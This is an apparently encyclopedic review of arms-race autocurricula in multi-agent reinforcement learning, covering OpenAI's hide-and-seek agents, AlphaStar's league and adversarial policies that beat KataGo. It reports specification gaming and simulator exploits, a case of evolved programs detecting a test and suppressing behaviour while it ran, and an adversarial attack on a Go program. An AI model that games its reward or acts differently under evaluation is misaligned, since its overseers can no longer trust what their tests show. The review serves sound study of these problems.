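# Arms-race autocurricula in multi-agent reinforcement learning and their relevance to AI safety

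## From evolutionary arms races to the autocurriculum, 1979 to early 2019

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that interacting learners generate for one another, with no designer choosing the tasks. The term dates from 2019 and comes from artificial intelligence research, but the idea is older and comes from evolutionary biology. When the learners compete, the sequence can become an arms race of adaptations and counter-adaptations. Several of the best-known game-playing programs gained their skill through this process. It matters for AI safety because nobody chooses the problems the learners solve, which makes their solutions hard to predict.

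These learners use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that indicates how well it did. Training makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely. In a board game the reward may arrive only at the end, so the training method has to divide the credit among all the moves that led to it. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Here the policy is a neural network. One complete play of the game is an episode. In self-play, an agent trains over many episodes against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent is always near its own level.

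The reward a designer specifies may differ from what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase to mean behaviour that scores well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. The paper places such behaviour on the same spectrum as Move 37, the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts in the match against Lee Sedol. Both came from a search for whatever earns reward, and whether people admire the result depends on how well the reward matched their intentions.

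### Arms races in biology

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage, say predators, may change the selection pressure on another, say prey, and so give rise to a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation. The blog post *Evolutionary arms races and life* (2013) quotes a passage in which they explain why this gives evolution a direction. A shift in the climate pushes a species one way for a while and the next shift is as likely to push it back, but rivals that are also evolving keep up the pressure in the same direction.

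Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races as between or within species, and as symmetric or asymmetric. Cuckoos and the birds that raise cuckoo chicks are in an asymmetric race between species, since the cuckoo must deceive and the host must detect the deception. Males competing with other males of their species are in a symmetric race within a species. They doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, because competing species tend to diverge instead of escalating. By this scheme, a chess program playing itself is in a symmetric race within one species, while the hide-and-seek game OpenAI used later in 2019 is asymmetric.

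Selection pressure can differ between the two sides of an asymmetric arms race. Dawkins and Krebs called one source of this imbalance the life-dinner principle. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal but may still breed, whereas a rabbit that loses dies. Selection should therefore act more strongly on rabbits, and prey should tend to stay ahead in the arms race.

Biologists still teach the principle, but it is weaker than it sounds. Humphreys and Ruxton, in *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*, review a string of objections, among them Peter Abrams's point from 1986 that a predator which fails often enough also dies. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the argument into equations. Their first model assumes that fitness is proportional to lifespan and asks which side gains proportionally more from a small improvement in its chances per encounter.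 Selection is stronger on the prey only when

b < (ap)² × (number of predators / number of prey) × (predators' background death rate / prey's background death rate)

where b is how sensitive predators are to starvation, a is how often each predator attacks, and p is the share of attacks that end in a kill. "Background" deaths are those that have nothing to do with the hunt. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, which makes the right-hand side small and the condition hard to meet. A given rabbit may seldom meet a fox, while every fox depends on meeting rabbits. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds with all else equal, and that all else seldom is.

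Much of this asymmetry disappears in the games researchers use to train machines. Most are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and in a two-player match the two sides face each other in every episode. If one side still pulls ahead, the more likely explanation is that its task is easier to learn.

### The argument of Leibo and colleagues

Forty years after Dawkins and Krebs, four researchers at the AI company DeepMind applied the idea to machine learning and gave it its present name. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that if intelligence is the ability to adapt to many complex environments, then making agents more intelligent requires a steady supply of new environments. People have to build these environments, much as they build video games, and the work is slow. They call this bottleneck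 the "problem problem".

Their example is a person alone at a 19-by-19 Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it by trial and error, there is nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block the black ones and the exercise becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board and stones have hardly changed, so all the added difficulty comes from an opponent who is also trying to win.

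Leibo and colleagues think life solved its own problem problem in this way, because each species' innovations alter the environment to which others must adapt. Early photosynthesising organisms, for instance, filled the air with the oxygen on which many later ones depend. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well a policy does relative to the alternatives. The change can be for the worse, as when prey evolve a defence and an old way of hunting stops working, or for the better, as when an animal drifts to an empty island and can forage in a way that crowding had made useless on the mainland. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges. Teachers and engineers design most curricula, but an autocurriculum arises from the learners' own interaction.

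In reinforcement learning, an agent that always does what has worked best so far (exploitation) may never discover anything better. This is an old problem, and designers usually address it by making the agent spend some effort on trying other things (exploration). Leibo and colleagues describe a way to avoid this trade-off, which they call "exploration by exploitation". The agent keeps doing whatever currently earns the most reward. As its rivals change, so does the most rewarding behavior, and the agent ends up trying new things without setting out to explore.

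This should produce skill, and not merely changes of strategy, because a player must both choose a strategy and learn to carry it out through a long series of elementary actions. Suppose the first player has settled on strategy A, against which all of the second player's options earn the same. The second player then has nothing to learn. When the first player switches to B, two of those options earn different amounts, and the second player has a reason to master the better one. That option is its best response, the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Once the second player can execute it, the first has a reason to switch again. Each switch therefore gives the other player something new to learn to execute, and may push it out of a mediocre habit it would otherwise have kept.

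Everything so far concerns what Leibo and colleagues call exogenous challenges, which come from rivals at the same level, as when one organism competes with another or one firm with another. A long run of these is an arms race, a term for which they cite Dawkins and Krebs. The other half of their thesis concerns endogenous challenges, which arise inside a group when its members fail to cooperate. Their main example is a shared pasture or fishery, where each user gains by taking a little more and all of them together ruin it. A group can respond with an institution, such as a rule that punishes people who take too much. But punishing others is a burden, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did it, so the group has a new cooperation problem one level up. If it hires watchmen, it must then decide who watches them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that each solution brings on another dilemma,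 which would make the sequence an autocurriculum in its own right, even without an outside rival. They saw a hint of this in earlier experiments, where some agents in a simulated resource-sharing game had learned to punish those that took too much.

The two kinds also interact. An ant colony whose workers cooperate well tends to beat one whose workers do not, so competition between groups can suppress conflict within them.

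### When escalation fails

Leibo and colleagues state explicitly that none of this guarantees progress, and they give rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. Suppose a learner always trains to beat its own previous version. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of wins against the latest opponent would show unbroken success, yet after three steps the learner is back where it started. This is a strategic cycle, in which A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

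*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper, explains precisely what has gone wrong. A game is transitive if every agent v can be given a rating f(v) such that the result of v against w is f(v) − f(w). In such a game, beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones too, so self-play steadily produces stronger agents. Rock-paper-scissors allows no such rating, since paper would have to rate above rock, rock above scissors, and scissors above paper. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, so the practical issue is how much of each a given game contains.

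Where no best agent exists, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move at random a third of the time. A learner can approach this equilibrium by training against all its past rivals and not only the newest. If the first version plays rock and each later version plays the best response to the whole pool of earlier ones, switching moves when two are tied, the versions run rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, and so on. The newest version's move still rotates, but the pool fills evenly, with four rocks, five papers and six scissors after fifteen versions. An opponent who can predict the next move of a learner that trains only against its newest rival wins every game. Against a player who draws at random from the pool of fifteen, the best reply gains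 an average of one point in fifteen games, and that edge shrinks as the pool grows.

Game theorists call this method fictitious play, and *Anticipatory fictitious play* cites a 2015 proof that a version of it for games with many moves converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof applies to exact calculation, which is not possible in large games. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes playing against a mixture of past strategies as one way to avoid the cycle, but DeepMind found this insufficient for the video game StarCraft II and built a league of specialised opponents instead.

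Cycles can also come from the learner. A neural network that trains only against recent opponents may forget how to beat old ones, so a tactic that died out long ago can return and win. Leibo and colleagues observe that successful self-play programs generally keep a large and varied stock of past policies to practise against. They suggest that humans have a similar advantage over other animals, which also have autocurricula, because an exceptionally long cultural memory lets human innovations accumulate instead of cycling.

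Leibo and colleagues were thinking of successes in simulated sumo wrestling and a capture-the-flag video game as well as in board games. TD-Gammon, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting with random play. With no built-in knowledge of good play, it matched an earlier program that had learned from expert games. A later version with some hand-designed features lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, and Robertie thought that a few of its strategies improved on the best human practice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules and starting with random play, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. During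 training, it dropped some chess openings that it had once played often. Leibo and colleagues take this as a sign that forgetting is sometimes harmless, presumably because the discarded openings were worse.

Chess, shogi and Go are favourable cases for self-play because both players can see the full state of the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind, but may cycle in poker and other games with hidden information. However, Leibo and colleagues cite work that found strategic cycles even in Go, among versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen.

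Their own paper offers a hypothesis and a classification but no new experiment. Asking whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, they answer "Perhaps not." The paper is about how intelligence grows in evolution and in machines, not about safety. But its definition of an innovation has a consequence for safety that they do not draw. They define an innovation as a new, robust and repeatable ability to solve problems, without requiring that a designer wanted the problem solved in that way. A dependable trick for exploiting a bug in the simulator would count, and within six months OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had found several such tricks.

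## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents and their exploits, September 2019

OpenAI ran the experiment that DeepMind's paper on autocurricula lacked. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable objects and observed how the agents learned to use them.

### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers, among boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, drag boxes and ramps, and lock objects in place so that only their own team can unlock them. An episode lasts 240 timesteps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent (96 steps), and the hiders can use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the arena. After that, each hider receives a reward of +1 while every hider is out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of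 them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents that stray too far outside the play area receive a penalty. Nothing else affects the reward, so moving a box helps a team only if it makes it easier to see or to stay unseen.

The agents learn by self-play. One neural network controls all the hiders and seekers, but each agent has its own memory and sees only what is in front of it and in its line of sight. According to OpenAI, the training algorithm was the one it also used to train its Dota 2 team and its robot hand. The algorithm compares the result of an episode with a predicted result, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. The prediction can use the positions of hidden objects and opponents, because the agents do not use the prediction when they play.

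### Six stages

At first, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts. During the preparation phase, they dragged boxes into doorways or up against walls and locked them there, so that the seekers could neither get in nor see in. It took the seekers another 75 million episodes to learn to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump inside. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building.

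Baker and colleagues had expected this ramp defence to be the final stage, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that none of the strategies so far had surprised them. They would have had little reason to change their minds over the next 270 million episodes, more than twice as many as had come before. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began "box surfing".

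Seekers cannot move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it. To surf, a seeker drags a loose box to the locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it across the arena to the fort, where the seeker can look over the wall. This works because agents in the simulation move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore grip the box and push itself forward, and the box moves with it. A person standing on a real crate could barely move it this way, because people push themselves forward by pushing backward on whatever is under their feet.

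The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before the seekers could move. Quanta Magazine places this sixth stage at 458 million games and surfing at almost 390 million, slightly later than the paper does. The hiders also kept building forts, so the strategies did not cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

One likely reason surfing took so long to emerge is that seekers are rewarded only if they complete the whole sequence. The seeker must fetch a box, bring it to the right place, climb the ramp, cross onto the box and steer towards the fort. A seeker that does everything except the last step earns no more than one that stands still. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after it has happened, so the whole sequence had to happen by accident, probably many times. Whatever its cause, the delay makes it harder to decide when a system has been tested enough. Had the team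 stopped at 350 million episodes, it would have concluded that the game supported four strategies. OpenAI says it did not know its environment supported some of the six that emerged. The AI researcher Richard Ngo later drew on results of this kind in his arguments about AI risk.

### What the escalation depended on

In a separate set of runs, Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience used in each policy update, and the agents did not always complete the sequence. With the standard settings, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or nearly 32 billion timesteps, to reach ramp defence. (The figure of about 110 million in the timeline above comes from a different run.) Larger batches greatly shortened training time, but above 32,000 they hardly changed the number of episodes needed. With batches of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence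 in the episodes allotted. A laboratory with less computing power could have run the same game with the same reward and seen three stages at most.

Baker and colleagues also found that removing the random walls and other differences between episodes reduced the six stages to four in some versions and two in others.

Other groups have reproduced the earlier stages. *SRL* (2023), a paper on a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, reports four stages in the same environment: chasing, forts, ramps and locked ramps. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages, in a simpler version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Neither paper describes box surfing, and the evidence for it comes from OpenAI itself.

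Agents that do not start from scratch get through the early stages far sooner. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a hider and a seeker built on a pretrained model played in rounds of five games. They saw the arena only as computer-generated images and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round they wrote down what they had learned to use in the next. The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and the seekers were climbing ramps by round 10 (about 50 games). In its abstract, *AgentGarten* presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency over the millions of episodes that conventional reinforcement learning needs. In the body, it warns against comparing the numbers directly, since the pretrained model already had knowledge of objects and tools. The model's training data may also have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which would make shelters and ramps less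 of a discovery.

### Exploits, bugs and fair play

Box surfing was one of several surprises. In early builds the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to grab a movable wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run backwards forever. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this among 26 stories of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning. OpenAI responded by adding outer walls and the penalty for leaving the arena. Hiders then discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would go through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, they trapped the seekers during the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, instead of guarding the food.

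Whether these exploits count as specification gaming depends on what the specification includes. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment, so they count exploiting a simulator bug as specification gaming, just like exploiting a badly chosen reward. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments but concede that the boundary is fuzzy. There may also have been no flaw, only a strategy the designers didn't think of. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 stories about programs that evolve by mutation and selection, puts such cases in their own category.

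When the hiders made the ramp vanish, they were clearly exploiting a fault in the simulator, because solid objects should not pass through walls. The reward was sound, since the hiders did stay hidden.

The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight, and running away forever achieved this without breaking any law of physics. The designers had assumed that the game would stay in one place, but neither the reward nor the arena enforced this. The behavior is specification gaming even on a narrow definition. Dharna and colleagues say that the case could have been classified under flawed rewards, but they put it under flawed environments because the team's fix changed both the reward and the environment.

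The choice of repair seems a poor way to classify a behaviour, because the same behaviour can then fall into different categories. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that were learning to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent AI then fought for them. Dharna and colleagues call this an environment exploit because the researchers changed the boundary, but say it would have been a reward exploit if the researchers had penalised the handover instead.

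Trapping the seekers seems legitimate. It did not rely on a physics bug, and the hiders' task was to keep the seekers from the food. A human team that thought of the same plan would get credit for it. The strategy might still have frustrated a researcher studying how agents guard a resource, because trapped seekers left the hiders with nothing to guard against, but that would be a problem with the experiment's design.

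Box surfing is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI traces it to the way agents apply force to themselves, which was a decision by the game's designers rather than an error in the physics engine. OpenAI also counted surfing as one of the six strategies and left it in. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Inverse that it was probably what surprised the team most, and told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting to see.

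Surfing seekers do find the hiders, so they do what the reward was meant to encourage. But if the environment was supposed to resemble the real world, it is flawed, because a robot that learned to surf in simulation would have learned a skill that is useless outside it. On balance, surfing exploits a flaw, even though the researchers liked it. This is consistent with the view of Krakovna and colleagues that there is no objective way to tell gaming from welcome novelty.

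### What an opponent adds

Agents also find exploits when they train alone. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded with the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. Those bred for swimming gained free energy by twitching small body parts very fast, because the simulator's simple method of calculating motion accumulated errors at high speed. Those bred for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, causing a collision error that threw them into the air.

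A rival gives agents a reason to keep searching. The boat can circle its lagoon for as long as training lasts, whereas ramps stopped working for the seekers once the hiders learned to lock them. A human designer can have the same effect, as Charles Ofria found in an experiment with self-replicating programs. He wanted to prevent them from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stopped replicating while it ran. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to use their speed-ups only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. This arms race moved only as fast as Ofria could notice each trick and devise a remedy. Two learning teams can respond to each other without waiting for a person, and Inverse reports that OpenAI's agents played nearly 500 million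 games in five days.

Adding an opponent also gives an agent something else to exploit. At a 1997 class tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

Having several learners also doesn't guarantee that they check one another. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a training method in which one agent sets tasks for two others and earns the amount by which its partner outscores the other agent. This is meant to produce tasks that are difficult but possible, because the partner shows that a task can be done and the other agent has to catch up. In a simulated robotics version, the task-setter appeared to tell the two apart, making things easy for its partner and applying much stronger forces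 to the other agent. The researchers never fully worked out how it recognised them.

It is less clear how far the escalation in hide-and-seek requires an opponent that keeps learning. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* includes a test of ramp use in which the hider's policy is fixed and only the seeker learns. The training uses prior knowledge of which versions of the task are easy, and the paper reports results comparable to those of specialised curriculum methods. So a designer who knows that ramps are useful can teach a seeker to use them without an arms race. OpenAI's researchers could not have designed such a curriculum for box surfing, because they had not thought of it.

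Baker and colleagues also compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no opponent and were rewarded for exploring. This form of intrinsic motivation counts how often an agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of boxes, the exploring agents moved boxes around with no evident purpose. When it covered everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the exploring agents did less with the objects. OpenAI concludes that competition will be the better source of "human-relevant skills" as environments grow. But the comparison somewhat favors hide-and-seek, because a fort is useful in that game and has no special value to an agent rewarded for novelty. The absence of forts is therefore weak evidence of what exploring agents could learn if they had a use for them.

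### Measuring what the agents had learned

The reward was a poor guide to all this. Because the game is zero-sum, the reward curve is flat both when the two teams improve at the same rate and when they have stopped learning. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, are better at showing whether a policy beats its predecessors, but they don't show whether it has found a new strategy or become better at an old one. The researchers could also track how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, but OpenAI notes that such statistics are ambiguous and that good ones will take a lot of work to design for larger environments. These statistics are also better at detecting behaviour that somebody has thought to look for. Total box movement, for example, would not by itself distinguish a seeker surfing on a box from a hider carrying one to a fort.

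Baker and colleagues therefore proposed testing the agents on other tasks. They gave the trained policy further training on five new tasks in a similar simulated world, and compared it with a policy pretrained by exploration and one trained from scratch. The hide-and-seek policy did modestly better on three: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an order it had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. It did no better at counting objects or at building a shelter around a target, although it had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' skills being "entangled", meaning that an agent cannot easily separate its ability to position a box from the game in which it learned to do so.

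Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised an objection in Quanta Magazine. He asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability of humans and higher animals to deal with new situations. The transfer tests suggest that the hide-and-seek agents are much closer to being fitted to one niche. That limits what anyone can infer from them about general ability, but it is less reassuring about exploits, since surfing required no understanding of anything outside the arena.

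Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game has a bounded set of strategies and, in its current form, will probably not go beyond six stages. They had wrongly expected it to end at four. The new forecast is easier to believe because the seekers have nothing left to move once the hiders have locked every box and ramp.

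## AlphaStar's league and the limits of self-play, from October 2019

StarCraft II has far more strategies than hide-and-seek, and no single strategy is best. Two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, took thousands of actions per game, and saw only the enemy units that its own units had found. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains how DeepMind trained AlphaStar and why self-play alone was not enough.

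### Cycles, forgetting and exploration

A StarCraft player who attacks at once can beat one who spends everything on economic growth. A player with solid defences can beat the early attacker, but then falls behind the one who concentrated on growth. Self-play can therefore cycle through these strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To measure how much a self-play agent forgets, Vinyals and colleagues tested it against all its past versions throughout training and recorded its lowest win rate each time. These averaged 46 per cent, so there was usually some older version that the newest one could not reliably beat.

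Exploration is harder still. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units might do better with aircraft, but it will lose games trying them until it can both build them and fly them skilfully. Vinyals and colleagues consider it highly improbable that random trial would produce the whole sequence of thousands of steps. Box surfing also helped only when the whole sequence was completed, but that sequence was far shorter.

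DeepMind therefore started from human play. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. During reinforcement learning it received a penalty for straying from the imitation policy and sometimes a bonus for following the build order of a randomly chosen human game.

To measure the effect of human data, the team trained versions of AlphaStar on one map, with one of the game's three races and a limit of ten billion steps. It rated them on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0. The version without human data scored 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent at 418. Imitation alone scored 936, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning with the penalty and the bonus scored 1,540.

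The agents did not discover good play through competition alone here, although a longer run might have done better. AlphaZero did start from random play, but it had the rules of its games and could use them to look ahead, which AlphaStar did not do. The result also limits what to expect from Leibo and colleagues' "exploration by exploitation", because a rival can make aircraft worth having without making them any easier to discover.

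### How the league works

DeepMind used league training to address cycles and forgetting. The league had twelve learning agents, four for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. At intervals, the system saved a copy of an agent, called a player, which no longer learned but stayed in the league as an opponent. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 players.

| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | When it restarts from the imitation policy |
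|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Main agents, current or past | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability after each copy |

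Only the main agents have to be strong overall. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and it earns full reward for a surprise attack that beats them, even if any careful opponent would repel it. The league then stores a copy of the exploiter, and the main agent keeps playing against that copy until it learns to counter it. The exploiter itself is reset to the imitation policy, so that its next search may find a different strategy instead of refining the last one. League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

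A newly reset main exploiter would lose nearly all its games against a current main agent and learn little from them. So when its win rate is below 20 per cent, it plays some of its games against past versions of the main agents.

To guard against forgetting, each main agent plays 15 per cent of its training games against past main agents it can no longer beat and against past main exploiters. If none of these opponents is hard to beat, the agent uses those games for more self-play.

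The league also has to choose among hundreds of stored players. Ordinary fictitious play draws them uniformly, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar used a variant called prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets stored player B with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over every candidate C. The usual choice of f is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents A finds hardest, more strongly as p grows. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents near A's own level. Main exploiters use the second version, as do main agents that are struggling, because an agent learns little from one heavy defeat after another.

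Suppose A has three past players to choose from and beats them in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games. With x(1 − x), the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, and the shares are 18, 50 and 32 per cent.

The formula matters most when a successful exploit is rare. In a league of 100 opponents, agent A might beat 99 of them 90 per cent of the time and always lose to the other, an exploiter. Under a uniform draw, A meets the exploiter about once in a hundred games and wins 89 per cent of its games overall, so training puts little pressure on it to change. With p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 1 and the other 99 opponents have a combined weight of 0.99, so A meets the exploiter in about half of the games drawn this way. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as approximately maximising the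 worst result instead of the average one.

### What the league achieved

In the simplified setting, self-play alone reached an Elo of 1,519, and an even mixture of self-play and prioritised play against past players reached 1,540. The Elo gain was small, but the average worst result against past versions rose from 46 to 71 per cent. Prioritised play without self-play prevented forgetting nearly as well (70 per cent) but reached an Elo of only 1,273. Playing against past players therefore preserved old skills, and most of the speed of improvement came from self-play.

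Exploiters also made the main agents stronger. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Neither type was trained to be a good all-round player, so the gain came from the challenges they posed to the main agents.

The full system then played people on Battle.net, the game's official online service. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races and rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. In its final 30 games with each race, it won 25 as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. The version that had only imitated human play rated above 84 per cent of players.

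The main agents also seemed to become harder to exploit. Main exploiters did worse against them as training went on, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 strategies that DeepMind kept out of the league for testing. But DeepMind had chosen these strategies by hand from human play, rather than training them to find the finished agents' weaknesses.

A ladder rating reflects a player's average strength against the opponents it happens to meet, so the ladder games also don't measure robustness, which depends on how badly the player can do against an opponent that sets out to beat it. Game theorists call the corresponding quantity exploitability, which is how much a best response to a strategy can gain beyond the value of the game under perfect play.

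AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and DeepMind stopped one round of testing early because players had identified it after 50 games. In the final round, DeepMind used several accounts to make identification harder. Anonymity was sensible for measuring a rating, but it prevented opponents from studying AlphaStar and returning with a plan to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play.

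When DeepMind announced an earlier version of AlphaStar in January 2019, it noted that StarCraft professionals had found it easy to beat AI systems by provoking mistakes, and suggested that league training could make AI safer in critical domains such as energy. That version beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, but he later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move its camera as a human does.

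### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

The most thorough attempt to exploit a program trained by self-play is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and the program can search possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The researchers estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

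Researchers trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, so only the adversary learned. It could place stones or pass like any other player, but while searching it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo. This closely resembles the training of AlphaStar's main exploiters, which also play against a specific target and practise on its earlier versions when the current one is too strong.

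The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It staked out one corner and left scattered stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules used in computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. Human players would normally treat such stones as dead, so the trick depends heavily on the scoring rules, but KataGo had trained under these rules.

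Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this patched version, so they trained a second adversary against it, using about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's own training. The second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a strategy that did not depend on scoring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

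The second adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won less often when KataGo searched more, but still took 82 per cent of 50 games at one million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, yet ordinary club players beat the adversary. These results form a strategic cycle that includes a superhuman program. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. The cycle depends on the adversary, which is not a strong player, so strong players may well still fall into a consistent ranking among themselves.

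Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, so the weakness was not limited to one network. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot with no computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

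A match in July 2026 gives a sense of how large that is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he chose an opening that reduced the contested area and then protected his lead. KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and was a different version from the one Pelrine faced, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Even so, the best human needed a handicap to win with sound play, while an expert who knew the right trick could win even after giving KataGo a handicap.

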